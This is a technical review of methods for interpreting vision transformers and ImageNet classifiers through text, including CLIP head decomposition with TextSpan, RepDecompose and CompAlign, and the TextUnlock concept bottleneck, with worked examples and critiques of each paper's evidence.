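A vision transformer turns each image patch into a vector called a token. It adds one extra vector, the class token, which gathers information for the final output. An attention head gives every token a weight, multiplies each token by a matrix and adds up the weighted results. An MLP layer then processes each token separately. Because every layer adds its output to a running total, the final class token equals its starting value plus everything the layers added. CLIP multiplies this total by a projection matrix P to reach the space it shares with text, and P can multiply each term separately:

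f(x) = P z₀ + Σₗ P mₗ + Σₗ Σₕ Σᵢ P aₗₕᵢ

Here z₀ is the class token's starting value, mₗ is the output of the MLP in layer l, and aₗₕᵢ is what head h in layer l adds from token i. Summing aₗₕᵢ over the tokens gives each head's contribution. Summing it over layers and heads instead gives each image location's contribution, which Gandelsman and colleagues plot as heatmaps.

The dot product with a text vector splits in the same way. If an image's dot product with "snow" is 0.6, one head might supply 0.5, another 0.2 and everything else −0.1.

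One step is not linear. Before the projection, CLIP subtracts the mean of the class token's entries and divides by their standard deviation, both of which depend on the image. Gandelsman and colleagues record these values while CLIP processes the image and then treat them as constants, so the terms still add up exactly for that image.

The sum includes only direct contributions. An early head may also change what later layers compute, but the sum includes that effect in the later layers' contributions.

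To find out which terms matter, the researchers replaced each one with its average over ImageNet's validation images (mean-ablation). Mean-ablating every MLP layer of ViT-L-14, a large CLIP model, lowered its ImageNet accuracy only from 75.25 to 74.12 per cent. Ablating all the attention layers before the last four also made little difference. The researchers therefore labelled only the 64 heads in the last four layers.

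### How TextSpan chooses phrases

A head's contribution is a vector, so a single phrase will rarely describe it. Gandelsman and colleagues' algorithm, TextSpan, looks for the phrases along which the contribution varies most between images:

1. Record the head's contribution for each image in a large set.
2. Encode a pool of candidate phrases with CLIP's text encoder, and keep only the part of each text vector that lies in the space the contributions span.
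3. Compute the dot product of every phrase with every contribution, and choose the phrase whose dot products have the highest variance.
4. Remove the direction of the chosen phrase from all the contributions and all the other phrases.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the list is long enough.

If r is the vector of the chosen phrase, step 4 replaces each vector c with c − (c · r / ‖r‖²) r. Suppose a head contributes (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1) and (−2, −1) to four images, and the pool contains three phrases:

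| Phrase | Vector | Variance in round 1 | Variance in round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | (1, 0) | 4.00 | already chosen |
| Crimson | (0.96, 0.28) | 3.76 | 0.08 |
| Striped | (0, 1) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

TextSpan chooses "red" and then "striped". "Crimson" describes the head almost as well as "red" does, but TextSpan omits it because little of the "crimson" vector remains after "red" is removed. With a slightly different set of text vectors, TextSpan could have listed "crimson" instead of "red".

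Variance also does not capture sign, so a head that moves the representation away from "snow" whenever snow appears can get the same label as a head that moves it towards "snow".

The researchers used 3,498 sentences written by ChatGPT. After seeing the first results, they asked it for more sentences on the themes they had found, such as colours and letters. Many heads' lists of top phrases have an obvious theme. One head's top phrases were "A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle" and "An oval", while another's mentioned six subjects, four people and the number 3. Such roles also have some independent support. According to *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026), Basile and colleagues studied the geometry of head outputs in 2025 and, like Gandelsman and colleagues, found late heads that respond to letters.

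With 60 phrases per head, the labels cover most of what CLIP needs for classification. The researchers replaced each head's contribution with the part that its 60 phrases span, mean-ablated everything else, and still got 72.77 per cent accuracy on ImageNet. The same number of random directions gave lower accuracy. This supports the 60 phrases as a set, but it provides little evidence about the first five or ten, which are usually the only ones people read.

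### Getting the sum from other transformers

*Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2024) extended the approach to five vision encoders that have no text encoder. DeiT, Swin and MaxViT are supervised models trained on ImageNet, while DINO and DINOv2 are self-supervised.

For CLIP's plain transformer, a researcher can derive the sum of contributions by hand. Swin, however, restricts attention to small windows that shift between layers, and it merges neighbouring patches. MaxViT alternates two other kinds of attention and contains convolutions. Some encoders output an average over all tokens instead of the class token. Each of these steps transforms what earlier layers contributed, so every architecture would need its own derivation. The software also doesn't normally compute a separate contribution for each head,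 because it joins the heads' outputs and multiplies them by one matrix.

Balasubramanian and colleagues automate the derivation with an algorithm called RepDecompose. It walks backwards through the computation graph, the record of operations that the software keeps while a model runs. When it reaches a linear operation g, it uses the rule g(a + b) = g(a) + g(b) to apply the operation to each term separately. When it reaches a non-linear operation, it stops and treats that operation's output as a single term. For one block with an attention layer and an MLP, this works as follows:

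1. At the final normalisation, RepDecompose divides every term by the recorded standard deviation and subtracts an equal share of the mean.
2. At the addition before it, the path splits into the MLP's output and the earlier running total.
3. On the MLP's path, the algorithm passes through the last weight matrix and stops at the non-linear activation function. The whole MLP thus becomes one term.
4. On the attention path, it passes through the output matrix and separates the heads. It does so by rewriting the joined vector as a sum of vectors that each contain one head's numbers and zeros elsewhere.
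5. It splits each head's weighted sum into one term per token, then stops at the block's input so as to leave out indirect effects.

The number of possible terms grows quickly, so the researchers separate only the heads and MLPs of the later layers and combine the rest into one vector. This leaves 65 components for DeiT, DINO and DINOv2, 134 for Swin and 156 for MaxViT. The researchers do not divide convolutional blocks further.

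### A separate map for each component

RepDecompose produces contributions in the target model's own space. The simplest way to translate them is to fit one linear map for the whole representation, as Moayeri and colleagues did, and apply it to every part. Balasubramanian and colleagues instead fit a separate linear map fᵢ for each contribution cᵢ, a method they call CompAlign. Training minimises

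average over images of [1 − cos(Σᵢ fᵢ(cᵢ), z)] + λ Σᵢ ‖fᵢᵀfᵢ − I‖

where z is CLIP's vector for the same image, I is the identity matrix, and the last norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The first term is small when the translated contributions add up to a vector that points the same way as CLIP's. It needs no labels or captions.

On its own, the first term leaves too much freedom. If two heads both respond to dogs, for example, training could shrink one head's contribution to zero and enlarge the other's without changing the sum. A researcher would then conclude that only one head responds to dogs. To prevent this, the researchers want the maps to meet two conditions for any vectors u and v with ‖u‖ ≤ ‖v‖:

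- Within a component, ‖fᵢ(u)‖ ≤ ‖fᵢ(v)‖. A head whose output varies more with shape than with texture should still do so after translation.
- Between components, ‖fᵢ(u)‖ ≤ ‖fⱼ(v)‖. Translation should not make a weak contribution larger than a strong one.

Together these conditions leave very few possible maps. If u and v have equal length, the first condition applies in both directions, so their translations must also have equal length. Each map therefore multiplies all lengths by one fixed number. Applying the second condition to u = v shows that this number, k, is the same for every map. A linear map that scales all lengths by k must also preserve angles, because lengths determine the dot product:

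u · v = ¼ (‖u + v‖² − ‖u − v‖²)

It follows that fᵢ(u) · fᵢ(v) = k² (u · v) for all u and v, which means fᵢᵀfᵢ = k²I. Every map is then a rotation or reflection, scaled by the same factor k. The second term of the objective pushes the maps towards this form with k = 1. Fixing k does not affect the first term, because the cosine does not depend on overall length.

The maps can often only approximate this ideal. The theorem allows no loss, but a map from DeiT's 768 dimensions to a 512-dimensional CLIP space loses some directions entirely, as does Text-to-Concept's aligner for a ResNet-50.

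A more serious limitation is that the conditions constrain lengths but not meaning. A map that swaps the directions for shape and texture satisfies both conditions perfectly but makes the labels wrong. Only the first term of the objective discourages such a swap, and it measures the sum of the contributions rather than any single one.

### A check against DeiT's own classes

DeiT allows a rare check of translated labels because its final layer has a weight vector for every ImageNet class in the same space as the contributions. Balasubramanian and colleagues ran TextSpan with these vectors in place of text vectors to get ten class names for each component without CLIP. They translated the contributions, ran TextSpan again with CLIP's text vectors for the ImageNet class names, and counted how many of the ten names appeared in both lists.

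| Way of translating | Exact matches | Cosine distance from CLIP's vectors |
|---|---|---|
| One map for all components | 8% | 0.23 |
| Separate maps | 15.5% | 0.18 |
| Separate maps with the orthogonality penalty | 18.5% | 0.17 |

Using separate maps nearly doubles the match rate, and adding the penalty raises it slightly more, but the best version still reproduces fewer than 20% of the names.

Two lists of ten names drawn at random from 1,000 would share 1 per cent of their names on average, so the translated labels do contain information. Comparing the lists for different components would give a better baseline, because TextSpan may favour certain names whatever the component does. In the researchers' example, "snorkel", "red wolf" and "gyromitra" (a mushroom) each appear with two of the three translation methods, although none resembles anything on the reference list.

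That reference list contains things found indoors, including "wardrobe", "medicine cabinet", "library", "shoji screen", "bathtub" and "dining table". CompAlign with the penalty found the last three of these. It also produced "filing cabinet" and "bookstore", which a reader might accept as near-synonyms for "medicine cabinet" and "library". Counting them would raise the score for this component from three to five. But four of the ten names it produced are plainly wrong: "Norwich Terrier" and the three wrong names given earlier.

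Exact matching is therefore too strict, and TextSpan makes it stricter. As with "red" and "crimson", choosing one of two similar names removes most of the other, so a tiny difference can decide which name appears. CLIP's text vectors and DeiT's class vectors also may not place the same names close together, so even a perfect map could produce two different lists. Researchers could measure this effect by training an ImageNet classifier on CLIP's own representations and comparing labels from its class vectors with labels from CLIP's text encoder. Without that measurement, it is unclear how much of the missing 81.5 per cent comes from errors in the maps.

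DeiT is a favourable case in other respects. The researchers chose the training settings using DeiT and reused them for the other encoders. DeiT and the maps were both trained on ImageNet, and the test uses ImageNet's class names. The test cannot check labels such as "rough texture" or "blue", because DeiT has no class vectors for them.

The check can't be run on DINO or DINOv2 because they have no class layer. A researcher could train a linear classifier on their outputs to get class vectors, but those vectors would partly reflect the classifier's training. For now, the labels of DINOv2's heads depend on the assumption that CompAlign works about as well on DINOv2 as on DeiT. On DeiT, a theme shared by most of the names in a component's list deserves far more trust than any single name.

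### Features spread over many components

Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that giving each component one role is usually a mistake. Many components encode the same feature, particularly in encoders trained on ImageNet. Single components in Swin and MaxViT hardly respond to any of the features tested, although several together do.

Their ablation of whole layers supports the same conclusion. They mean-ablated one layer after another, starting from the last, and measured accuracy on ImageNet. Ablating the last few layers reduced the accuracy of CLIP and DINOv2 to zero. DeiT, DINO, Swin and MaxViT reached zero only after more than half their layers had been ablated, and MaxViT lost very little accuracy from the first four ablations.

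The researchers infer that encoders trained on ImageNet store useful features redundantly. Class labels can't be the reason, because DINO learned without them. But DINO and DINOv2 differ in more than their training images, so comparing them doesn't show that ImageNet causes the redundancy.

Instead of one label per component, the researchers compute a score for every pair of component and feature. They describe a feature such as "pattern" by a few phrases, including "spotted pattern" and "striped pattern", and turn the text vectors into perpendicular directions b₁, b₂ and so on. The score for component i is

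average over j of corr(bⱼ · fᵢ(cᵢ), bⱼ · Σₖ fₖ(cₖ))

where corr is the correlation over ImageNet's validation images. A component scores highly for "pattern" if its contribution rises and falls along these directions together with the whole representation.

The researchers describe this correlation as a component's importance for a feature, but it does not measure the size of the component's contribution. If the whole representation measures 10, 20 and 30 on three images and a component contributes 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the component gets a perfect score while supplying only 1 per cent of the total.

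To check the scores, they ranked the components by a second measure, which compares each component's similarity to a phrase with CLIP's similarity to that phrase. The average rank correlation between the two orderings ranged from 0.68 for DeiT to 0.85 for MaxViT. For DINOv2, it was 0.88 for animals and 0.86 for locations, but only 0.51 for shapes. These correlations support the scores less than they seem to, because CompAlign trains the translated sum to match CLIP's vector, which makes the two measures similar by design. Both would be wrong if a map gave a direction the wrong name.

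Image retrieval provides evidence that depends less on the maps. The researchers used the scores to select components that respond to one feature more than to others, then compared images by those components' contributions in the target model's own space. For a handbag with a leopard print, the "pattern" components retrieved leopards, while the "fabric" components retrieved other glossy bags. These components therefore specialise to some extent. However, the examples are only illustrations, and the researchers adjusted the number of components for each image.

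They also split the translated contributions by token to mark where an object is. On DINO, the resulting heatmaps classified 75.8 per cent of pixels correctly as object or background, compared with 70.5 per cent for Grad-CAM and 73.1 per cent for a later method designed for transformers. The heatmap for a class name therefore tends to highlight the right part of the image, even for an encoder trained without labels. However, as with TEXTER's test on image regions, a correct location doesn't confirm that the exact name is right.

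### Removing the components that follow the background

If a component's label is right, removing it should affect the model in a predictable way. Both groups of researchers tested this on Waterbirds, a set of pictures of water birds and land birds against backgrounds of water or land. Models often rely on the background and misclassify a water bird on land.

Gandelsman and colleagues read the TextSpan phrases for each head of ViT-L-14 and mean-ablated the heads whose phrases described locations. Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose from 47.7 to 72.9 per cent. When they ablated five random sets of ten heads instead, the best set reached 57.7 per cent. In the larger ViT-H-14, ablating the location heads raised accuracy much less, from 37.2 to 43.3 per cent.

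Balasubramanian and colleagues chose the ten components in each model that scored high for "location" relative to the bird classes. They rebuilt the dataset without backgrounds that already contained birds, so their figures for CLIP aren't directly comparable. The following table gives accuracy in per cent before and after the ablation:

| Model | Water bird on land | Land bird on water | Water bird on water | Land bird on land |
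|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 50.7 → 74.6 | 53.4 → 74.4 | 92.0 → 81.4 | 94.8 → 85.7 |
| DeiT | 73.3 → 81.5 | 78.7 → 88.6 | 98.5 → 97.1 | 99.1 → 98.0 |
| DINO | 80.0 → 91.1 | 83.2 → 94.3 | 98.5 → 94.4 | 98.2 → 95.6 |
| DINOv2 | 96.7 → 98.1 | 97.1 → 97.8 | 99.4 → 98.9 | 100 → 99.7 |
| Swin | 83.4 → 87.1 | 89.3 → 92.3 | 98.9 → 98.9 | 99.4 → 99.4 |
| MaxViT | 79.6 → 81.4 | 77.7 → 83.2 | 95.9 → 94.2 | 97.0 → 96.1 |

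Removing the ten components raised accuracy in all six models where the background was misleading, and lowered it or left it unchanged where the background was helpful. This is expected if the components carry information about the background. Removing components at random would more likely lower accuracy in both cases, although the researchers report no such control. DINOv2 gained very little because it made few mistakes to begin with.

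The result is the best evidence so far that labels from CompAlign can describe what components of DINO and DeiT do. It supports the broad label "location" for ten components together, but not a label for any one of them, let alone a specific phrase such as "beach".

### Heads in CLIP without a clear label

TextSpan also gives incoherent labels to some heads in CLIP, so some of the problems on other encoders may not come from translation. One CLIP head's first three phrases were "An image with dogs", "A picture of a bridge" and "A photo with the letter R". Gandelsman and colleagues suggest that such a head may have no coherent role, that the pool may lack the right phrases, or that the head may make sense only together with other heads.

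Madasu, Lal and Howard (2025), in *Pruning the Paradox*, measured how common this is in six CLIP models. They took the top five TextSpan phrases for each head in the last four layers and used ChatGPT to name the concept the phrases shared. A phrase counted as consistent only if three language models all classified it as fitting the concept. All five phrases were consistent for 16.7 to 32.8 per cent of heads, depending on the CLIP model. For 5 to 17 per cent of heads, at most one phrase was consistent. ChatGPT labelled one of these heads "professions", although its phrases included descriptions of Italian pizzerias, a motor race and a leg.

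Requiring three judges to agree makes these figures somewhat pessimistic. Even so, in every model at least two thirds of the heads had a phrase that didn't fit. So a mixed list for a DINOv2 head is weak evidence that the map into CLIP's space has failed.

Coherent labels seem to reflect what heads do. When Madasu and colleagues switched off the location heads of a ViT-B-16, its accuracy at recognising the country in a photograph fell from 22.8 to 14.1 per cent, while switching off heads for unrelated concepts had little effect. But heads with incoherent labels can also affect accuracy. In another ViT-B-16, switching off the least consistent heads lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, from 82.8 to 75.4 per cent. Switching off about twice as many of the most consistent heads lowered it only to 78.9 per cent.

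A whole head may be too large to label. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, split the matrix that a CLIP head applies to its tokens into 64 pairs of directions, with one direction in each pair that the head reads and one that it writes. They use singular value decomposition, which needs only the model's weights, not images. They then describe each written direction as a weighted combination of a few related phrases. The phrases for one direction were "pink red", "red telephone" and "scarlet reds", which are more specific than a "colour" label for the whole head.

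On Waterbirds, Gentile and colleagues raised worst-group accuracy from 47.9 to 70.6 per cent by setting to zero only the contributions of directions linked to backgrounds, compared with 68.0 per cent when they did the same to the whole heads that TextSpan had linked to backgrounds. This advantage is uncertain, because Gandelsman and colleagues reached 72.9 per cent with whole heads by replacing the contributions with their averages instead of zeros.

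The same decomposition would be easy to compute for DINOv2, since its weights are public. Labelling the directions with words would still require maps into CLIP's space, which can give individual directions the wrong meaning.

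## Using class names in place of CLIP

Any label that depends on a map into CLIP's space can inherit mistakes from CLIP or from the map. A classifier's class names provide another link to language, without a second vision model. The final layer has one weight vector per class, so an ImageNet classifier pairs each of 1,000 English names with a vector in its own space.

A developer could score "fins" in an image the same way the classifier scores its classes if they had a vector for "fins" in the same space. The dictionary has no vector for "fins" because it is not a class.

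Researchers use text encoders trained only on text to extend the dictionary to other words. Such an encoder places "fins" near "goldfish" because people use the two words in similar contexts. A small trained network then connects the text encoder's space to the classifier's, and the 1,000 class names are the only words that link the two.

### Predicting class vectors from names

Sammani and Deligiannis (2025), in *Zero-Shot Natural Language Explanations*, train the small network to predict a class's weight vector from its name:

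1. Put each class name into the sentence "an image of a …" and run it through a text encoder called MPNet. This gives a text vector tᵢ for class i.
2. Train a network M to turn tᵢ into a vector that points in the same direction as wᵢ, the weight vector of class i. The classifier and the text encoder stay fixed.
3. Run any other phrase through the text encoder and M, then compute the cosine similarity between the result and an image's representation f.

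The loss is

Σᵢ [1 − cos(M(tᵢ), wᵢ)]

summed over the 1,000 classes. Training uses no images and takes about ten seconds on one graphics card.

A thousand examples are so few for learning to predict the 2,048 numbers in a ResNet-50 weight vector that many different maps would fit them equally well. To make M less dependent on the exact examples, the researchers randomly delete parts of the text vectors during training and add a learned gate that scales each number in the output.

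They tested whether M works for new names by training it on 900 classes and holding back the other 100. For images of the held-back classes, they then checked how often the right name scored highest. With the loss alone, a ResNet-50 got 5.9 per cent right. Deleting parts of the text vectors raised this to 17.2 per cent, and adding the gate raised it to 33.3 per cent. The accuracies for several classifiers, in per cent, were:

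| Classifier | All 1,000 names as candidates | Only the 100 new names |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 33.3 | 50.9 |
| DINOv2-B | 21.5 | 43.5 |
| BEiT-L/16 | 10.8 | 54.1 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 2.8 | 33.5 |
| ViT-L/16 | 2.2 | 46.6 |

Random guessing would score 0.1 and 1 per cent. M evidently puts many new names in roughly the right region, but a class it was trained on usually lies closer to the image. With all 1,000 names as candidates, 21 of the 38 classifiers scored below 10 per cent. Sammani and Deligiannis note that low figures are normal for this kind of test. The new names are still names of objects, like the ones M learned from, but phrases such as "a bright red glow" have less in common with anything in the dictionary, so M probably places them less accurately.

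M is also inexact for the names it was trained on. When the researchers trained it on all 1,000 classes and replaced a ResNet-50's weight vectors with its predictions, ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.1 to 63.4 per cent. One likely reason is that the loss fits only the direction of each weight vector, while the classifier's scores also depend on the vector's length.

The loss of almost 13 points weakens the main argument for the method's faithfulness. Sammani and Deligiannis considered training a text encoder to match the image representations directly, as CLIP does, but rejected this because the new text vectors would replace the classifier's weights and change its output. They argue that predicting the existing weights preserves the output, but the loss shows that it does so only roughly.

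They also tested the phrases that M matches to images. Adding the 15 best-matching phrases to the class names raised the ResNet-50's accuracy from 63.4 to 73.7 per cent, which they take as evidence that the phrases are faithful. This test is partly circular. The best-matching phrases are the ones M places closest to the image representations, so adding them should move the predicted class vectors closer to those representations, even if the phrases describe something the classifier doesn't use.

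Some of the phrases are odd. For a photograph of a tench, a freshwater fish, the best match for the BEiT-L/16 classifier was "10 legs". Sammani and Deligiannis suggest that the fish's fins look like legs once the transformer has cut the image into patches. A simpler possible explanation is that M put "10 legs" in the wrong place.

### From phrases to sentences

The same researchers use M to write whole explanations. They keep the language model GPT-2 unchanged but add a few trainable vectors, called prefixes, that influence which words it produces. For each image, the procedure is as follows:

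1. GPT-2 proposes 512 possible next words.
2. The text encoder and M turn each resulting sentence into a vector in the classifier's space.
3. The cosine similarities to f, passed through a softmax, become target probabilities for the 512 words.
4. An optimiser adjusts the prefixes towards these targets, and GPT-2 then picks the next word.
5. The procedure continues to the end of the sentence and repeats until there are 20 sentences.
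6. CLIP compares all 20 with the photograph, and the one with the highest similarity becomes the explanation.

One classifier labelled a photograph of a leatherback turtle "volcano", and the explanation included "fire burning on the volcano lava flows" and a bright red glow. Sammani and Deligiannis conclude that the classifier is not robust to changes in colour. This may be right, but almost any sentence about volcanoes mentions fire and lava. Because the classifier's output was "volcano", f lies close to the volcano vector, and the search would favour such sentences whatever caused the mistake. A developer could test their conclusion by correcting the colours in the photograph and running the classifier again.

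The last step reintroduces CLIP, which the method was supposed to avoid. Sammani and Deligiannis use it because they want to score the sentences with a model that was not used to generate them. This is a sensible precaution against a search that exploits errors in M, but it means CLIP's scores determine which explanation the user reads. CLIP compares each sentence with the photograph and has no access to the classifier. If one of the 20 sentences describes the photograph well and another describes the classifier's mistake, the description of the photograph will tend to score higher.

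Selecting explanations by CLIP score also affects the evaluation. On ResNet-50, the method's explanations had an average CLIP score of 30.6, compared with 28.5 for the best of four models trained on human-written explanations. But the method picks the best of 20 candidates by CLIP score, while the trained models produce each explanation in a single pass.

For another measure, which does involve the classifier, Sammani and Deligiannis use an image generator to turn each explanation into a picture, then compare the classifier's representation of that picture with its representation of the original photograph. The ResNet-50 explanations scored 0.708, within the trained models' range of 0.703 to 0.710. The DINOv2-B explanations scored 0.314, clearly below the trained models' 0.354 to 0.362. They object that cosine similarity ignores the length of the vectors, but the loss they use to train M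 ignores it too. These scores do not support the claim that the explanations follow the classifier more closely than human-written training data would allow.

Yamauchi and colleagues object that this method, like Text-to-Concept, describes what is visible instead of what drove the prediction. Sammani and Deligiannis report a failure case that fits this objection. For an image classified as a pill bottle, the explanation mentioned garlic powder in a spice jar, apparently because of jars in the background.

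### TextUnlock

TextUnlock works in the opposite direction. Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis (2025), in *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models*, train a network that moves image representations into the space of MiniLM, another text encoder. They run the ImageNet training images through the classifier and record the probability oᵢ that it gives to each class. The network turns the representation f into a vector g with 384 numbers, the length of MiniLM's text vectors. If uᵢ is the text vector of "an image of a …" followed by the name of class i, and sᵢ is the cosine similarity of g and uᵢ, the loss for one image is

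−Σᵢ oᵢ log [ exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ) ]

The loss is smallest when the similarities to the class names match the classifier's probabilities as closely as possible. It doesn't use the correct label. If the classifier gives a photograph of a shark 70 per cent for "tench" and 30 per cent for "goldfish", those probabilities are the targets. This suits a method meant to explain the classifier's mistakes.

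The published formula can't fully reproduce confident predictions because, unlike CLIP's loss, it doesn't divide the cosines by a small temperature before the softmax. Even if g had a similarity of 1 to one class name and −1 to the other 999, that class would get a probability of only 0.7 per cent. The network can still learn to rank the classes correctly. Sammani and colleagues report only accuracy, so their claim that it preserves the classifier's whole distribution would need a separate check.

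The network is also more powerful than its description as lightweight suggests. For a ResNet-50, it has three layers of weights and about 27 million parameters, slightly more than the ResNet-50 itself. Moayeri and colleagues limited their aligner to an affine map so that it could not compute new features of its own. TextUnlock gives up this protection in exchange for accuracy. With one layer fewer, the ResNet-50's result fell from 75.8 to 74.0 per cent.

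### A concept bottleneck that needs no training

Once images and text share a space, a developer can compare an image with any word. Sammani and colleagues use this to build a concept bottleneck model called U-F²-CBM (unsupervised, CLIP-free and label-free). Their concept bank contains the 20,000 most common English words. For each class, they remove its name, its synonyms, and the names of broader categories and related species, so that the model cannot explain "tiger shark" with "tiger", "shark" or "fish".

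Let C be the matrix whose rows are the text vectors of the concepts, and U the matrix whose rows are the text vectors of the class names. If g is written as a row, the concept scores are

g Cᵀ

Text-to-Concept's bottleneck then trained a linear layer to predict classes from such scores. U-F²-CBM instead takes the weight between a concept and a class to be the similarity of their text vectors, which gives the matrix C Uᵀ. Multiplying the two steps gives the class scores:

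(g Cᵀ)(C Uᵀ) = g (CᵀC) Uᵀ

The Gram matrix CᵀC in the middle depends only on the concept bank. Without it, the expression would be g Uᵀ, the scores that TextUnlock assigns directly to the classes.

To illustrate both forms, suppose text vectors have two numbers, and the classes are "goldfish" at (1, 0) and "lemon" at (0, 1). The concepts are "fins" at (1, 0) and "orange" at (0.6, 0.8). An image has g = (0.8, 0.6).

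| Concept | Score for the image | Weight for "goldfish" | Contribution to "goldfish" | Weight for "lemon" | Contribution to "lemon" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fins | 0.80 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Orange | 0.96 | 0.6 | 0.58 | 0.8 | 0.77 |
| Total | | | 1.38 | | 0.77 |

The Gram matrix has the rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64), and multiplying g by it gives the same totals. The prediction is "goldfish", mainly because of "fins". None of the weights in the table came from the classifier.

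### How accurate the bottleneck is

Sammani and colleagues applied TextUnlock to about 40 ImageNet classifiers and report an average loss of about 0.2 percentage points. For the 38 classifiers whose figures they list, the average is 0.26. The bottleneck costs a little more. These are accuracies on the ImageNet validation images, in per cent:

| Classifier | Original | TextUnlock | U-F²-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
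| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 75.8 | 73.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | 81.1 | 80.7 | 79.3 |
| Swin-Base | 83.6 | 83.2 | 82.2 |
| DINOv2-B | 84.2 | 84.4 | 82.6 |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 87.5 | 87.3 | 86.4 |

The U-F²-CBM paper concludes that its method outperforms bottlenecks built on CLIP, and many of its figures support this. The best CLIP-based results it lists are 72.9 per cent for a ResNet-50 and 79.5 per cent for a ViT-B/16. The ViT-B/16 result is slightly above U-F²-CBM's 79.3 per cent for the standard classifier, although a version with improved training reaches 83.2 per cent.

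The comparison reflects differences between the classifiers more than differences between the bottlenecks. All of U-F²-CBM's classifiers were trained on ImageNet's labelled images, while CLIP's image encoder was trained on general web captions, and ImageNet labels were used only to train the final layer. "Unsupervised" describes only how U-F²-CBM obtains its concept weights. A more informative comparison would measure how much accuracy each bottleneck loses relative to the model it explains.

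High accuracy is also weak evidence that the words are right. If CᵀC were a multiple of the identity matrix, the bottleneck would make exactly the same predictions as TextUnlock. Twenty thousand random directions in 384 dimensions nearly satisfy this condition, so a bottleneck that used meaningless random directions as its concepts should be nearly as accurate as the originals.

On ViT-B/16, the general list of common words scored 79.3 per cent, compared with 76.4 per cent for concepts that a language model wrote for the classes. Sammani and colleagues attribute the difference to false associations in the generated concepts. The formula may also explain it. If common words cover the text space more evenly, the Gram matrix would be closer to a multiple of the identity.

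### Where "fins" gets its score

Sammani and colleagues make a reasonable case for avoiding CLIP. A bottleneck that uses CLIP's concept scores can pass CLIP's tendencies on to another model, such as classifying an object by the writing on it. They add in the 2026 conference version that Text-to-Concept in practice interprets CLIP instead of the classifier, whereas TextUnlock interprets the classifier in its own space.

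TextUnlock computes its concept scores in MiniLM's space, and its loss ties images to that space only through class names. Two classifiers could both be certain that a photograph shows a goldfish, one because of the orange colour and the other because of the shape of the fins. Their probabilities would be the same, so the same value of g would minimise the loss for both. With a perfectly trained network, "fins" would therefore get the same score in both explanations, and that score would depend only on how MiniLM relates "fins" to the class names.

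Sammani and colleagues present this as a strength. Words such as "freshwater", "fins" and "orange" lie near "goldfish" in the text space, and the researchers expect the network to link images with these words as well as with the class name. These associations are mostly true of goldfish, but the classifier may not have learned them.

In practice, the network is not perfect, and g may contain more information than the class probabilities. The probabilities themselves can also reveal attributes, for example if visible fins slightly raise the probabilities of other fish. There is some evidence that g reflects differences between classifiers. When the researchers used TextUnlock to caption a photograph of a dog with vegetables, BEiT-L/16 produced words for both, ConvNeXtV2 only for the vegetables and ViT-B/16 only for the dog. But ImageNet has classes for dogs and vegetables, so these differences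 in which objects the classifiers detected don't show that the method can identify which parts or properties of a dog a classifier relies on.

The method's most convincing examples don't settle this either. For a photograph of a dumbbell, the top concept was "lift arm on the side". Researchers already knew that ImageNet classifiers associate dumbbells with arms, because most of the training photographs of dumbbells include one. But text about dumbbells also mentions lifting arms, so the phrase could have come from MiniLM alone. Photographs of dumbbells on a rack would help separate the two explanations, because the phrase should score lower on them if it reflects the classifier's use of the arm.

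Another example points more clearly to the text encoder. When Sammani and colleagues compared hammerhead sharks with tiger sharks, the concepts found only for hammerheads included "harpoon" and "lobster hammer". The researchers relate both concepts to the shape of the shark's head. However, they had not removed words resembling the class name for this comparison, and "lobster hammer" shares the word "hammer" with "hammerhead".

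The drawback of replacing CLIP with MiniLM is that MiniLM learned words only from text, so its vector for "fins" contains no direct information about what fins look like. CLIP learned the word from captions attached to photographs, some of which showed fins. A label derived from class names may therefore describe something typical of the class that is not in the image, whereas a CLIP-based label may describe something in the image that the classifier did not use.

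### Drakes, singers and the researchers' replies

The text encoder's influence is easy to see when a class name is ambiguous. A drake is a male duck, but MiniLM associates the word more strongly with the musician, so the concepts for images of the bird included "Rihanna", "Robbie" and "lyric". The African grey, a parrot, produced "Ethiopian", "Tanzania", "purple" and "blue", of which "Tanzania" could only have come from the class name.

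Sammani and colleagues name this as the method's main limitation and give four replies:

- Correct concepts, such as "duck" for the drake, still appear near the top.
- The wrong associations contribute only about 0.01 per cent of the class score.
- The problem is much less severe with a concept bank written for ImageNet.
- CLIP-based bottlenecks have the same problem.

The small contribution is less reassuring than it sounds, because the average across 20,000 concepts is only 0.005 per cent. If the figure of 0.01 per cent is for a single word, "Rihanna" contributes about twice the average. Correct words near the top may have similarly small shares, and a list of the top five would then explain almost none of the prediction.

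A concept bank without singers and countries would prevent these errors, though accuracy would drop somewhat if a language model wrote the bank. It would also make the remaining errors harder to notice. The same process can put "Rihanna" in the explanation for a duck and "fins" in the explanation for a goldfish. Readers can easily see that "Rihanna" is wrong, but they may accept "fins" even if the classifier doesn't use fins.

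CLIP's text encoder also confuses meanings, as with the two senses of "crane". This is a fair reason not to consider TextUnlock worse than the alternatives, but it doesn't make TextUnlock's labels more faithful.

The researchers also compared the top concepts with those that CLIP finds in the same images. The normalised mutual information, which ranges from 0 to 1 (perfect agreement), was 0.68 for DINOv2 and 0.71 for a ViT-B/16. This suggests that many of the words suit the images. The comparison can't show that the classifier uses what the words describe, because CLIP has no information about the classifier.

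A better check would be to run TextUnlock twice on the same classifier with different text encoders. Sammani and colleagues tried four encoders on a ResNet-50 and found that accuracy stayed between 75.7 and 75.8 per cent, but they did not compare the resulting concepts. If the top words differed between runs, the difference could not come from the classifier, since it was the same in both.

### Changing the concept scores

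The researchers tested the concepts by intervening on them. They took ten ImageNet classes and had a language model write five concepts for each, such as "freshwater" and "fins" for the tench. For every image they then set the scores of its own class's five concepts to zero:

| Classifier | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 96.8 | 76.0 | −20.8 |
| ResNet-101 | 97.0 | 76.8 | −20.2 |
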